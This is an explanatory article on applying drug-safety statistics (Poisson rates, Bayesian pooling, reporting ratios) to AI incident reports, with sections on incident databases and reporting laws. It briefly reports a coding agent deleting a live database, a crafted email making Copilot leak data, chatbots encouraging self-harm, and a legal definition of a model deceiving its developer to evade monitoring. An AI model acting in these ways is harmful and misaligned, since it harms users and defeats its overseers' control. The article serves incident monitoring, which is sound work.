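# Pooling Rare AI Incident Reports Across Deployments with Methods from Drug Safety

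## Why small incident counts mislead, and what pooling does about it

Pooling means using data from several groups together to estimate the rate in each of them. Drug-safety researchers have relied on it for decades, because the data on a single medicine seldom include enough cases of any one serious side effect to estimate its rate reliably. AI incidents, events that implicate an AI system in harm, present the same problem because serious ones are rare, people report only some of them, and the reports are spread across many deployments. A deployment is one AI system in use in one setting, such as a given model inside a given product.

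In a hypothetical example, an analyst tracks the chat assistants that four health insurers offer their members for medical questions. All four assistants run on the same underlying AI model, called the base model. The analyst is worried about members putting off urgent care because of an assistant's answer. Over one year, this happened zero times at insurer A, twice at B, six times at C and twelve times at D.

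By count, D looks worst. But D's assistant handled 30 million sessions that year, C's handled 10 million, and A's and B's handled 1 million each. Sessions here measure exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred; for drugs the measure is often patient-years, and for cars, miles. Dividing incidents by exposure gives harm rates per million sessions of 0 at A, 2 at B, 0.6 at C and 0.4 at D. By rate, B looks worst, A looks perfectly safe, and D looks fairly good despite having more incidents than the other three together. Rates are better to compare than counts, but the analyst should be concerned that the highest and lowest rates both belong to the deployments with the least use. This happens very often, and chance is enough to explain it.

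### How much chance does to a small count

Suppose incidents happen independently of one another, at a steady rate of λ per million sessions. The number of incidents y in E million sessions then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

P(y) = (λE)^y × e^(−λE) / y!

The expected count is λE, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between the actual and expected counts, is its square root. If a deployment's expected count is 100, the actual count will typically be about 10 higher or lower, but if the expected count is one, the actual count will often be zero or two.

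The four insurers together had 20 incidents in 42 million sessions, or 0.48 per million. If that were the true rate everywhere, a deployment with 1 million sessions would have a 62% chance of no incidents in a year and an 8% chance of two or more. There are two deployments of that size, so the chance that at least one of them has two or more is about 16%. B's rate is four times the overall rate, but a result like it could easily occur even if the insurers had the same true rate.

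(The independence assumption does real work here. If one bad software update misleads forty members in an afternoon, the forty reports amount to nearly one event as far as the rate of bad updates goes, and an analyst who treats them as forty will be far too confident.)

When the count is zero, the raw rate is zero and the usual error bar shrinks to nothing. The analyst can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising. With a true rate λ and exposure E, the chance of no incidents is e^(−λE). Setting it to 5% gives λE = 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after no events in n uses, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in n. For insurer A the limit is 3 per million sessions, which is higher than the rate of 2 per million that made B look bad. A would need 6 million clean sessions to bring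 the limit down to 0.5 per million.

The same arithmetic explains why drug regulators keep monitoring a medicine after approving it. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants. If none of 3,000 people suffers a given harm, it could still affect one user in 1,000. That rate is the upper limit of what official product summaries call "rare" (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000), so a trial programme of the usual size can find no cases of a side effect that later injures hundreds of people per million treated.

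### Pooling the four deployments by hand

The analyst can improve on the four raw rates by starting with an estimate of which rates are plausible for assistants of this kind. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about a rate before looking at a deployment's own data, and the posterior is the distribution that results from combining the prior with those data. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for rates. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b.

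Suppose the analyst picks Gamma(2, 4), in units of incidents per million sessions. Its mean is 0.5, and it puts 95% of the probability between about 0.06 and 1.4. The updating is simple. As a function of λ, the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of the data is proportional to λ^y × e^(−λE). Their product is

λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ)

which is again a gamma distribution, with settings a + y and b + E. So the analyst just adds the incidents to a and the exposure to b. The prior behaves as if someone had already watched 4 million sessions and seen two incidents. The posterior mean for each insurer is (2 + y)/(4 + E), which for B is (2 + 2)/(4 + 1) = 0.80.

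| Insurer | Incidents | Sessions (millions) | Raw rate per million | Posterior mean | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.22 to 1.75 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.25 to 1.03 |
| D | 12 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.65 |

A no longer looks perfect. Its estimate is almost the same as D's, but its interval is more than twice as wide because A has had a thirtieth of D's use. B is still the deployment to look at first, with an 81% probability that its true rate is higher than A's. That probability is high enough to justify reading B's two reports carefully, but it is weak grounds for shutting down B's assistant.

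The raw rates are an example of no pooling: each deployment's estimate uses its own data and nothing else. Complete pooling would give all four insurers the common figure of 0.48 and treat every difference between them as noise. Partial pooling estimates each group's rate from its own data and the other groups' data together, and lands in between. The movement of a noisy estimate towards a common value is called shrinkage, and a rearrangement of the posterior mean shows how far each estimate moves:

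posterior mean = w × (raw rate) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = E/(E + 4)

With 1 million sessions, w is 0.20, so the estimates for A and B give only a fifth of the weight to their own raw rates. With 10 million sessions, w is 0.71, and with 30 million it is 0.88, which is why D's estimate hardly moves.

The calculation above resembles partial pooling but isn't strictly that, because the analyst chose the prior by hand. A hierarchical model instead treats the deployments' rates as draws from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution from their data, so C's and D's records inform the estimates for A and B. The choice of prior matters most where data are thinnest. Replacing Gamma(2, 4) with Gamma(20, 40), which has the same mean but assumes much less heterogeneity (true variation between groups beyond chance), lowers B's estimate from 0.80 to 0.54.

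The best argument for using partial pooling instead of raw rates is that it has a lower average error. If true rates vary between deployments exactly as Gamma(2, 4) describes, then for a deployment with 1 million sessions, the root-mean-square error is 0.71 per million for the raw rate, 0.35 for a flat guess of 0.5, and 0.32 for the partially pooled estimate. With 30 million sessions, the three errors are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.12. Partial pooling has the smallest error at both sizes, though it is only slightly better than the flat guess in the small deployment and the raw rate in the large one. The same rule works across the range, so nobody has to decide in advance how much data is enough.

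Pooling tends to pull the estimates for truly unusual deployments too close to the average. If B's assistant really does cause 2 incidents per million sessions, then the estimate of 0.80 is far too low, and it will stay too low for some time. After 10 million sessions at that rate, with 20 incidents on record, it would still be only 1.57. An analyst who fears missing a dangerous product more than raising a false alarm should look at the upper end of B's interval, 1.75, as well as its middle.

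Pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one group's rate to be higher than another's. This is a weaker assumption than equal rates. The analyst may be sure that the four insurers' rates differ, as long as there is no way to tell beforehand which are higher. But if B's members are mostly over 75, or B's engineers removed the instruction to recommend an ambulance for chest pain, the analyst has a reason to expect a higher rate at B, and shrinking B's estimate towards the others would hide the difference that matters. The usual remedies are to include the known difference in the statistical model or to pool B only with deployments that share it. A common base model makes it plausible that the four rates are related, but it cannot establish exchangeability, because much of the risk depends on who uses a product and for what.

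### Trial data and spontaneous reports

The hand calculation needed a full count of incidents and a known number of sessions. Drug-safety researchers have both for randomised trials but neither for voluntary reports. They pool both kinds of data, using methods that look similar and are easy to confuse.

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to the drug or to a control arm. They know how many patients are in each arm, they look for harms according to a plan, and the control arm shows how often the same harms occur without the drug. Pooling several trials therefore combines comparisons that are sound but small. However, trials are short and limited in size, and they leave out many of the patients who will later take the drug.

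A spontaneous report is one that somebody sends in because they suspect a harm. It describes what drug safety calls an adverse event, a harmful occurrence after use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused it. Nobody knows how many people used the product without trouble or had trouble and didn't report it, and there is no control arm. If r is the probability that an event is reported, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean r × λ × E. In a trial, the exposure E is known and r is close to 1, which leaves the event rate λ to estimate. In a database of spontaneous reports, the analyst sees only the count. Two reports about B's assistant would fit a rate of 2 incidents per million sessions with every incident reported, or equally well a rate of 20 per million with one in ten reported.

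Shrinkage doesn't correct this bias. It reduces error from chance, but moving a biased rate towards the average of other biased rates leaves the bias in place. For this reason, drug-safety analysts mostly don't estimate harm rates when they have only reports. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that it uses disproportionality analysis because the number of exposed patients is missing. This method compares how often people report a harm with one product and with all others. It can also use shrinkage, as in the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, which *SurVigilance* (2025) lists among the established methods.

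Some useful data falls between trials and spontaneous reports. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* compares the FDA's national report counts for a group of imaging agents with records from 37 heart-ultrasound laboratories in one health system in Georgia. There was no randomised control arm, but the health system tracked its adverse events in detail and knew how often it had given the agents (the exposure), so the researchers could calculate rates per 10,000 administrations. An AI company that logs its own sessions is potentially in the same position. People outside the company usually have only the reports, which is the normal situation with AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls the existing legal duties to report these incidents narrow and fragmented.

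### The FDA's reporting system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the largest American collection of such reports. Until 2026 it handled about 6 million adverse event reports a year in seven separate databases. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single platform to replace them, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS immediately replaced FAERS, which covered drugs and biological products, and VAERS, which covered vaccines. The FDA scheduled MAUDE, the medical device database, to follow in May. AEMS publishes reports in near real time, while FAERS released them quarterly.

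AEMS does not entirely replace some of the older systems. Fiscus notes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and requirements have not changed; AEMS displays the data. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that their duties to submit reports have not changed either. AEMS mostly changes how easily outsiders can view the data.

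Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million drug reports on the public dashboard on its first day, of which 2.9 million involved a death. By comparison, Balendran and colleagues cite a tally of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, which is less than the number of reports the FDA receives on an average day.

Even a large database of reports is hard to interpret. In Lakhan's data, 38.5% of the reports lack the patient's age. The arthritis drug Humira has the most reports of any product, 662,612, against 289,723 for the diabetes drug metformin. This does not show that Humira is riskier, because the counts also depend on how widely doctors prescribe each drug, how long it has been on sale and how readily people report. The FDA warns that the system contains duplicates, that it has not verified the reports,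 and that a report does not establish cause. Visitors to the dashboard must first acknowledge a notice that AEMS data alone "cannot be used to establish event rates". For medical devices, FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* gives the reasons: people under-report, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and there is no information on how often people use the devices. In the notation above, r and E are missing, and y is doubtful.

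FDA staff still use the reports to look for signals, which are indications that a product may cause a harm. A signal warrants investigation but does not by itself prove that the product causes the harm. Every quarter, FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the products for which staff have found a signal. The FDA then evaluates each potential risk, and some evaluations find that the drug is not associated with it.

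### Proposals to carry drug-safety monitoring over to AI

Balendran and colleagues credit Embi (2021) with the word "algorithmovigilance", which means monitoring algorithms' adverse effects in healthcare. Embi modelled it on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety. Their paper extends the analogy to five practices. Evaluation would continue after a system's approval, with data from other hospitals and later periods. Patients, clinicians, operators and developers could all file case reports of an "adverse AI-system reaction", with details of the software version, hardware, data pipeline and sequence of events. Hospitals would adopt a common vocabulary for data and models. To find causes, investigators would try to reproduce the error and test the system's components separately, much as a doctor may stop a drug and then restart it to see whether the reaction returns. Each system would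 also come with a document listing its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency.

A list of frequencies requires rates, and none of the five practices is a method for estimating a rate from a handful of reports. The paper is still useful for pooling, because a case report that records the exact version of a system would let an analyst work out which deployments share a base model. Without that field, the analyst would have little basis for deciding which deployments to group.

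*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI as a first step towards using data to judge the benefits and costs of regulation. It names VAERS as one precedent, alongside the American systems for reporting aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and cyberattacks.

The most detailed design comes from *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. They acknowledge earlier proposals, including one by Guha and colleagues in 2023 for mandated disclosure of adverse events and one by Dai and colleagues in 2025 for structured incident reporting. After reviewing reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, they recommend two tiers. Core AI developers would have to report a narrowly defined set of severe events, and anyone could report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue for a narrow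 definition because broad criteria bring in so many low-priority reports that an agency has more trouble finding the real threats. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so the FDA would receive reports of AI failures in medical devices, and the existing aviation safety system would receive those in aviation.

The two tiers would produce quite different data. Mandatory reports of severe events should have a high reporting probability, but there would be very few per deployment. Insurers A and B are in this situation, where partial pooling helps most. Voluntary reports would be more plentiful, but their reporting probability is unknown and probably differs from product to product. Adding the two counts would give a total with no clear meaning.

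A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a good count either. American device makers have had to report serious harms for decades, but for much of that time the FDA let some of them file periodic summaries instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ which found that this practice continued through exemptions never made public after the FDA said in 2019 that it was ending it. Manufacturers identified no device or use problem in 57% of the summary reports. They marked another 11% as describing a single adverse event when those reports covered several, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

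## Deciding what counts as one incident

Comparing the four insurers' counts makes sense only if all four count the same thing. Suppose B logs every member who waits an hour too long for urgent care, while D logs only members who end up in hospital. B's higher rate would then come from its definition, and no one could tell this from the counts alone. Or suppose B's two incidents were one member who complained twice, once by phone and once by email. Removing the duplicate would lower B's pooled estimate from 0.80 to 0.60 per million sessions, nearly as large a change as the tighter prior made.

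Before pooling reports, the analyst needs a case definition (which events qualify), a counting unit (a person, a conversation or an event) and a way to find duplicates. Drug-safety staff have standard approaches to all three.

### How drug safety standardises its cases

The basic record in drug safety is the individual case safety report, which describes one patient. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and an adverse event. Staff add later information under the same case number instead of opening a new case.

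Reporters describe the same harm in different words, so drug safety staff code each report with standard terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. MedDRA has five levels. A reporter's "heart attack" is a lowest-level term, which belongs to the preferred term "myocardial infarction". Analysts usually count at the level of preferred terms, of which there are more than 20,000. This one belongs to "ischaemic coronary artery disorders", then "coronary artery disorders", and finally "cardiac disorders", one of 27 system organ classes. Some preferred terms belong to several organ classes, but each has one primary class to prevent double counting in totals. MedDRA also has ready-made lists of terms for conditions that span several classes, including one for suicide and self-injury.

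The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case. To find such duplicates, software compares pairs of reports field by field and gives each agreement a weight:

weight = log₂ [P(fields agree, if same case) / P(fields agree, if different cases)]

Two unrelated reports give the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex adds only about 1 point to a pair's score. Agreement on the date of onset adds about 8.5, because unrelated reports from the same year share that date only about once in 365 times. Disagreements subtract points, and staff can review the pairs with high scores. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of reports, built its matching program vigiMatch on this principle. The method can wrongly merge separate cases. After a mass vaccination, for example, many people of the same age may report the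 same reaction on the same day. A faulty update to an AI system could produce the same pattern.

### Where AI incident records come from

AI incidents have no shared report form or dictionary, and each of the main public collections sets its own rules. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit mostly news articles, which human editors group into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. Curators compile the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by hand. The newest collection covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the search of 17 kinds of source used to build it.

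| Source | Near misses | What one record stands for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included | An incident, sometimes a cluster of related ones |
| OECD monitor | Kept apart as "hazards" | A cluster of news articles, ideally about one event |
| AIAAIC | Included | An incident or controversy |
| Agent Incident Registry | Included, with a label | An event, campaign, security advisory or vulnerability |

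The registry's label separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, which is realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. There was no documented harm to customers, so Kumar and colleagues classify that case as demonstrated. An analyst estimating a harm rate needs this distinction to count near misses separately.

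By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 plus 5,312 hazards. Duplicates account for some of the gap. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, but newspapers often return to an incident weeks or years later, when somebody sues or a journalist writes about the trend. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, the later article can become a second incident.

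The same paper describes how incidents get lost on the way to a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If each of these six steps succeeded 70% of the time, only 12% of incidents would get through. Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be lost than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user has a good chance of being included, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear.

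The registry shows how much selection can distort a simple proportion. Realised harm occurred in 179 of its 202 records of real-world attacks and spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of its 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of records with realised harm, 38%, therefore depends largely on how much security researchers publish, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail.

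### What the reporting laws count

A legal duty to report could supply a uniform case definition, at least within one jurisdiction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main candidates. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which must involve actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

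California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
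- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

| Law | Near misses | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
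| California SB 53 | Deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, so it probably creates few duties until those rules apply. A separate article requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the chapter on those models has applied since August 2025.

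Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, which starts in 2027. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) notes that California's governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting.

None of this would help much with the four insurers. Under the New York law, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A member staying home with chest pain because of a chatbot's answer falls far below that threshold. The reports will also be hard to obtain. New York exempts them from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, and California's law doesn't require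 anyone to publish them. Analysts outside government will therefore keep using the public databases and will have to apply their own case definition.

### Writing the case definition as a question

*A pragmatic classification framework* contains a template for this called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in the sentence "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the insurers, it could read as follows:

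- Subject: sessions between members and the assistant
- Opportunity: the member describes symptoms that need urgent care
- Risk event: the member puts off that care because of the assistant's answer
- Timeframe: one calendar year

Filling in the template reveals a weakness in the earlier calculation, which divided incidents by all sessions, including those about bills and lost cards. Suppose urgent symptoms come up in 1 in 20 of B's sessions but only 1 in 100 of D's. This harm could then have occurred in 50,000 of B's sessions and 300,000 of D's. B had two incidents and D had twelve, so both had a rate of 40 per million of these sessions, whereas the earlier calculation made B look five times as dangerous as D.

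The template's subject also determines the counting unit. If the assistant misleads the same member in two sessions, that counts as two incidents when the subject is the session and one when it is the member. Either subject works if every deployment uses the same one.

A definition can be too narrow for the data. If the subject is a teenager and the risk event is a completed suicide with a chatbot's assistance, a database may contain very few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the analyst should widen the definition. It's best to settle the definition before comparing deployments, because an analyst who has seen the counts may be tempted to choose one that makes a particular deployment look bad.

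### Twelve entries and up to 110,025 harms

A test of the template aimed to estimate how many conversations per year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harms each one represented. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total.

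The researchers found that six of the 12 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composite narratives, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. They covered a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The OpenAI and persona entries account for the enormous total. The OpenAI entry also shows why the template separates opportunity from risk event, since the number of users with suicidal thoughts isn't the number of bad answers they received.

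The researchers found 77 matching records for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIID estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD records | 8 | 77 |
| OECD individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

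Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold, or at least five-thousandfold in a year. None of the rows is a good estimate of the true number of harmful conversations, which the researchers put in the millions using company data.

Kumar and colleagues avoid such jumps by giving each event, campaign or coordinated advisory one record in their registry, regardless of the number of victims. Under this rule, 12 entries cannot be counted as more than 12 cases.

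Counting events also suits the Poisson model better, because the victims of a single failure aren't independent cases. Suppose a deployment averages four incidents a year, of which 90% harm one person and 10% harm 100 people. The expected number of victims a year is 4 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 43.6, with a standard deviation of the square root of 4 × (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 100²), or about 63. An analyst who counted each victim as a separate incident in a Poisson model would get a standard deviation of only 6.6.

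A count made under this rule does not show scale. One record may stand for a single deleted file or for a malware campaign with thousands of victims, and Kumar and colleagues caution against assuming that each record represents the same number of affected people. An analyst can keep both kinds of information by modelling the number of events and storing the number of victims, as a range, in a separate field. Composite narratives can be useful background but should not be counted as events, and safety tests need their own category.

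Pooling across deployments also requires deciding how to count harm that one model causes in many of them, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If an update to the shared base model made all four insurers' assistants give the same bad advice, the registry's rule would produce one record, but a pooled statistical model requires a count for each deployment. A reasonable compromise is one record per cause per deployment, with a common identifier for the cause so that nobody mistakes the four records for four independent failures.

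Merging databases also requires explicit rules for duplicates. To find duplicates among 602 candidate records, Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed each proposed link, and 487 records remained, so almost a fifth of the candidates were duplicates. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents. They counted an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits and investigations as one incident.

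### Coding the harm and checking the coders

After deciding what counts as one case, the analyst has to sort the cases by type. AI researchers have several coding schemes, but none is a shared standard like MedDRA in drug safety. The harm framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme classifies what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one scheme for causes and another that sorts harms into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The AIID hosts all of these, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

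Twenty-four categories are very few compared with MedDRA's 20,000 preferred terms. A chatbot that talks someone out of calling an ambulance and one that invents a legal citation could both be classified as false or misleading information. How broad the categories are can also change a finding. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed each type of AI risk in their securities filings. With 24 risk types, 50% of the incidents they matched to filings belonged to a type that the company never disclosed, compared with 42% with the seven broad domains.

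Two people who code the same incident will sometimes disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each accept 10% of entries as matches, they will agree on 82% of entries by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is only 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

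Human coders agree only moderately well when classifying AI incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people independently code incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80. Kappa was 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case where harm was unconfirmed. Causes and potential harms appear harder to code than harms that have happened, which is another reason to keep near misses out of the main count.

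Language models now classify incident reports about as consistently as people do. In the SORT study, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, judged whether entries fully matched a question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, its average kappa with human raters was 0.69, compared with 0.56 among the humans. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. However, the study had only three or four raters per question and ran the model once. Despite its higher average, the model also agreed with humans less than they agreed with each other on whether the vehicle entries described the right kind of event (kappa 0.51 versus 0.80).

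Allmendinger and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.92 against one human coder on 100 incidents. They also compared it with a smaller model from the same company. Over three runs, the two models' kappa ranged from 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but from 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. The lower agreement about the deployer is worrying for pooling, because an error there puts the incident in the wrong group.

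Even an accurate coder can fill a rare category with false matches. If a database has 1,460 entries and 12 of them are true matches, wrongly accepting just 1% of the others adds about 14 false cases. Because rare events produce few matches to check, a language model can do the first search, and a person can then read every match, along with a random sample of the rejected entries to see what the model missed.

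### The fields a report needs

Many of these problems are easier to solve when somebody first writes the report than years later from a newspaper article. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that initial reports ask only for what reporters can reasonably provide, such as the system, its context of use, the main type of harm, its approximate extent and the suspected cause. Follow-up reports can add technical detail under the same identifier. For pooling, the minimum is somewhat more specific:

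| Field | Why pooling needs it |
|---|---|
| Case identifier, with links to earlier reports | To merge follow-ups and duplicates |
| Date of the event, marked as known or estimated | To match incidents with exposure in the same period |
| Product and deploying organisation | To assign the case to a deployment |
| Base model and exact version | To find deployments that share a model |
| Setting: users, task and country | To judge whether deployments are comparable |
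| Harm code, and whether harm occurred | To apply one case definition and separate near misses |
| Number of people harmed, as a range | To record scale without inflating the event count |
| Suspected cause, with a shared identifier | To recognise one failure across several deployments |
| Who reported it, and how it came to light | To study differences in reporting |

The version field should cover more than the base model. An insurer can change its assistant's instructions or sources of medical information without changing the model, and either change could alter the rate of harm.

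Every field also needs an "unknown" option, because public sources often leave out technical details. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records lack information on whether safeguards worked, and none establishes what access the agent had to its tools. An analyst who guesses the base model from the product's name and the date may put the incident in the wrong pool. If the field is marked "unknown", the analyst can run the calculation with and without the incident to see how much the result depends on it.

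## Screening a table of reports when exposure is unknown

When drug-safety analysts don't know how many people took each drug, they can use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms in the reports on different drugs. If 4% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, against 1% of the reports on all other drugs, analysts should investigate why.

### The proportional reporting ratio

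Suppose a database holds 4,200 reports about AI systems, 200 of them about a system called X. An analyst wants to know whether X gives harmful medical advice unusually often, and sorts the reports into a two-by-two table.

| | Harmful medical advice | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 8 | b = 192 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 40 | d = 3,960 | 4,000 |

The white paper *Data Mining at FDA*, by the FDA, describes the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) as the foundation of many screening methods. It is the harm's share of reports on one product, divided by its share of reports on all the others:

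PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (8/200) / (40/4,000) = 0.04/0.01 = 4

The usual approximate 95% interval comes from adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d)) on the logarithmic scale. Here it runs from 1.9 to 8.4, and most of that width comes from the 1/a term, because a is only 8.

(Papers differ on which way round to divide. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, compare X's share of the reports of this harm, 8 of 48, with its share of all other reports, 192 of 4,152. That gives 3.6. An analyst who compares ratios from two software packages should check this first.)

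### Why exposure cancels out

As before, the expected number of reports on X about harm h is reporting probability × true rate × exposure, or r_h × λ_h × E. The harm's share of X's reports is therefore

(r_h × λ_h × E) / (sum of r_k × λ_k × E over all harms k)

E appears in every term, so it cancels, and the PRR is the same whether X has a thousand users or a hundred million. Anything else that multiplies all of X's reports by the same factor also cancels. If publicity doubles every kind of report on X, then X has 16 reports of harmful medical advice out of 400, and the PRR is still 4.

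Publicity about only some harms doesn't cancel out of the PRR, so the PRR can change while the true rates stay the same. If newspapers write about X's medical advice and those reports double while the rest stay the same, X has 16 medical-advice reports out of 208, and the PRR rises to 7.7. If they write about everything except medical advice and the other reports double instead, X has 8 out of 392, and the PRR falls to 2.0.

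Publicity is a bigger problem for AI reports than for drug reports because many AI incident records begin as news. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, 6,129 came from the OECD's news monitor. A news story is usually about one harm, so a typical burst of publicity distorts the ratio.

The PRR also depends on how many reports X receives about other harms. Suppose X's developer fixes half of its other problems, and those reports fall from 192 to 96. Medical advice now accounts for 8 of 104 reports, and the PRR rises from 4 to 7.7 because X got safer in other respects. Conversely, a system that is ten times as dangerous as its rivals in every respect has a PRR of 1 for every harm. A PRR of 4 is therefore a reason to read the eight reports, but it doesn't mean that X's users face four times the risk.

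### Shrinking the ratio

The PRR does not adjust for small counts. *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) gives an example from reports on dietary supplements. A single report pairs an unspecified vitamin product with a cardiac function test. The expected count for this pair is about 0.0003, and the observed count is 3,356 times that. The PRR is infinite because no other product in the table has a report of this event.

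Large tables produce dozens of such results. A table of 60 AI systems and 24 types of harm has 1,440 cells. If each cell has an expected count of 0.05, about 70 cells will contain at least one report even when the systems don't differ, and each of those cells will have a ratio of 20 or more.

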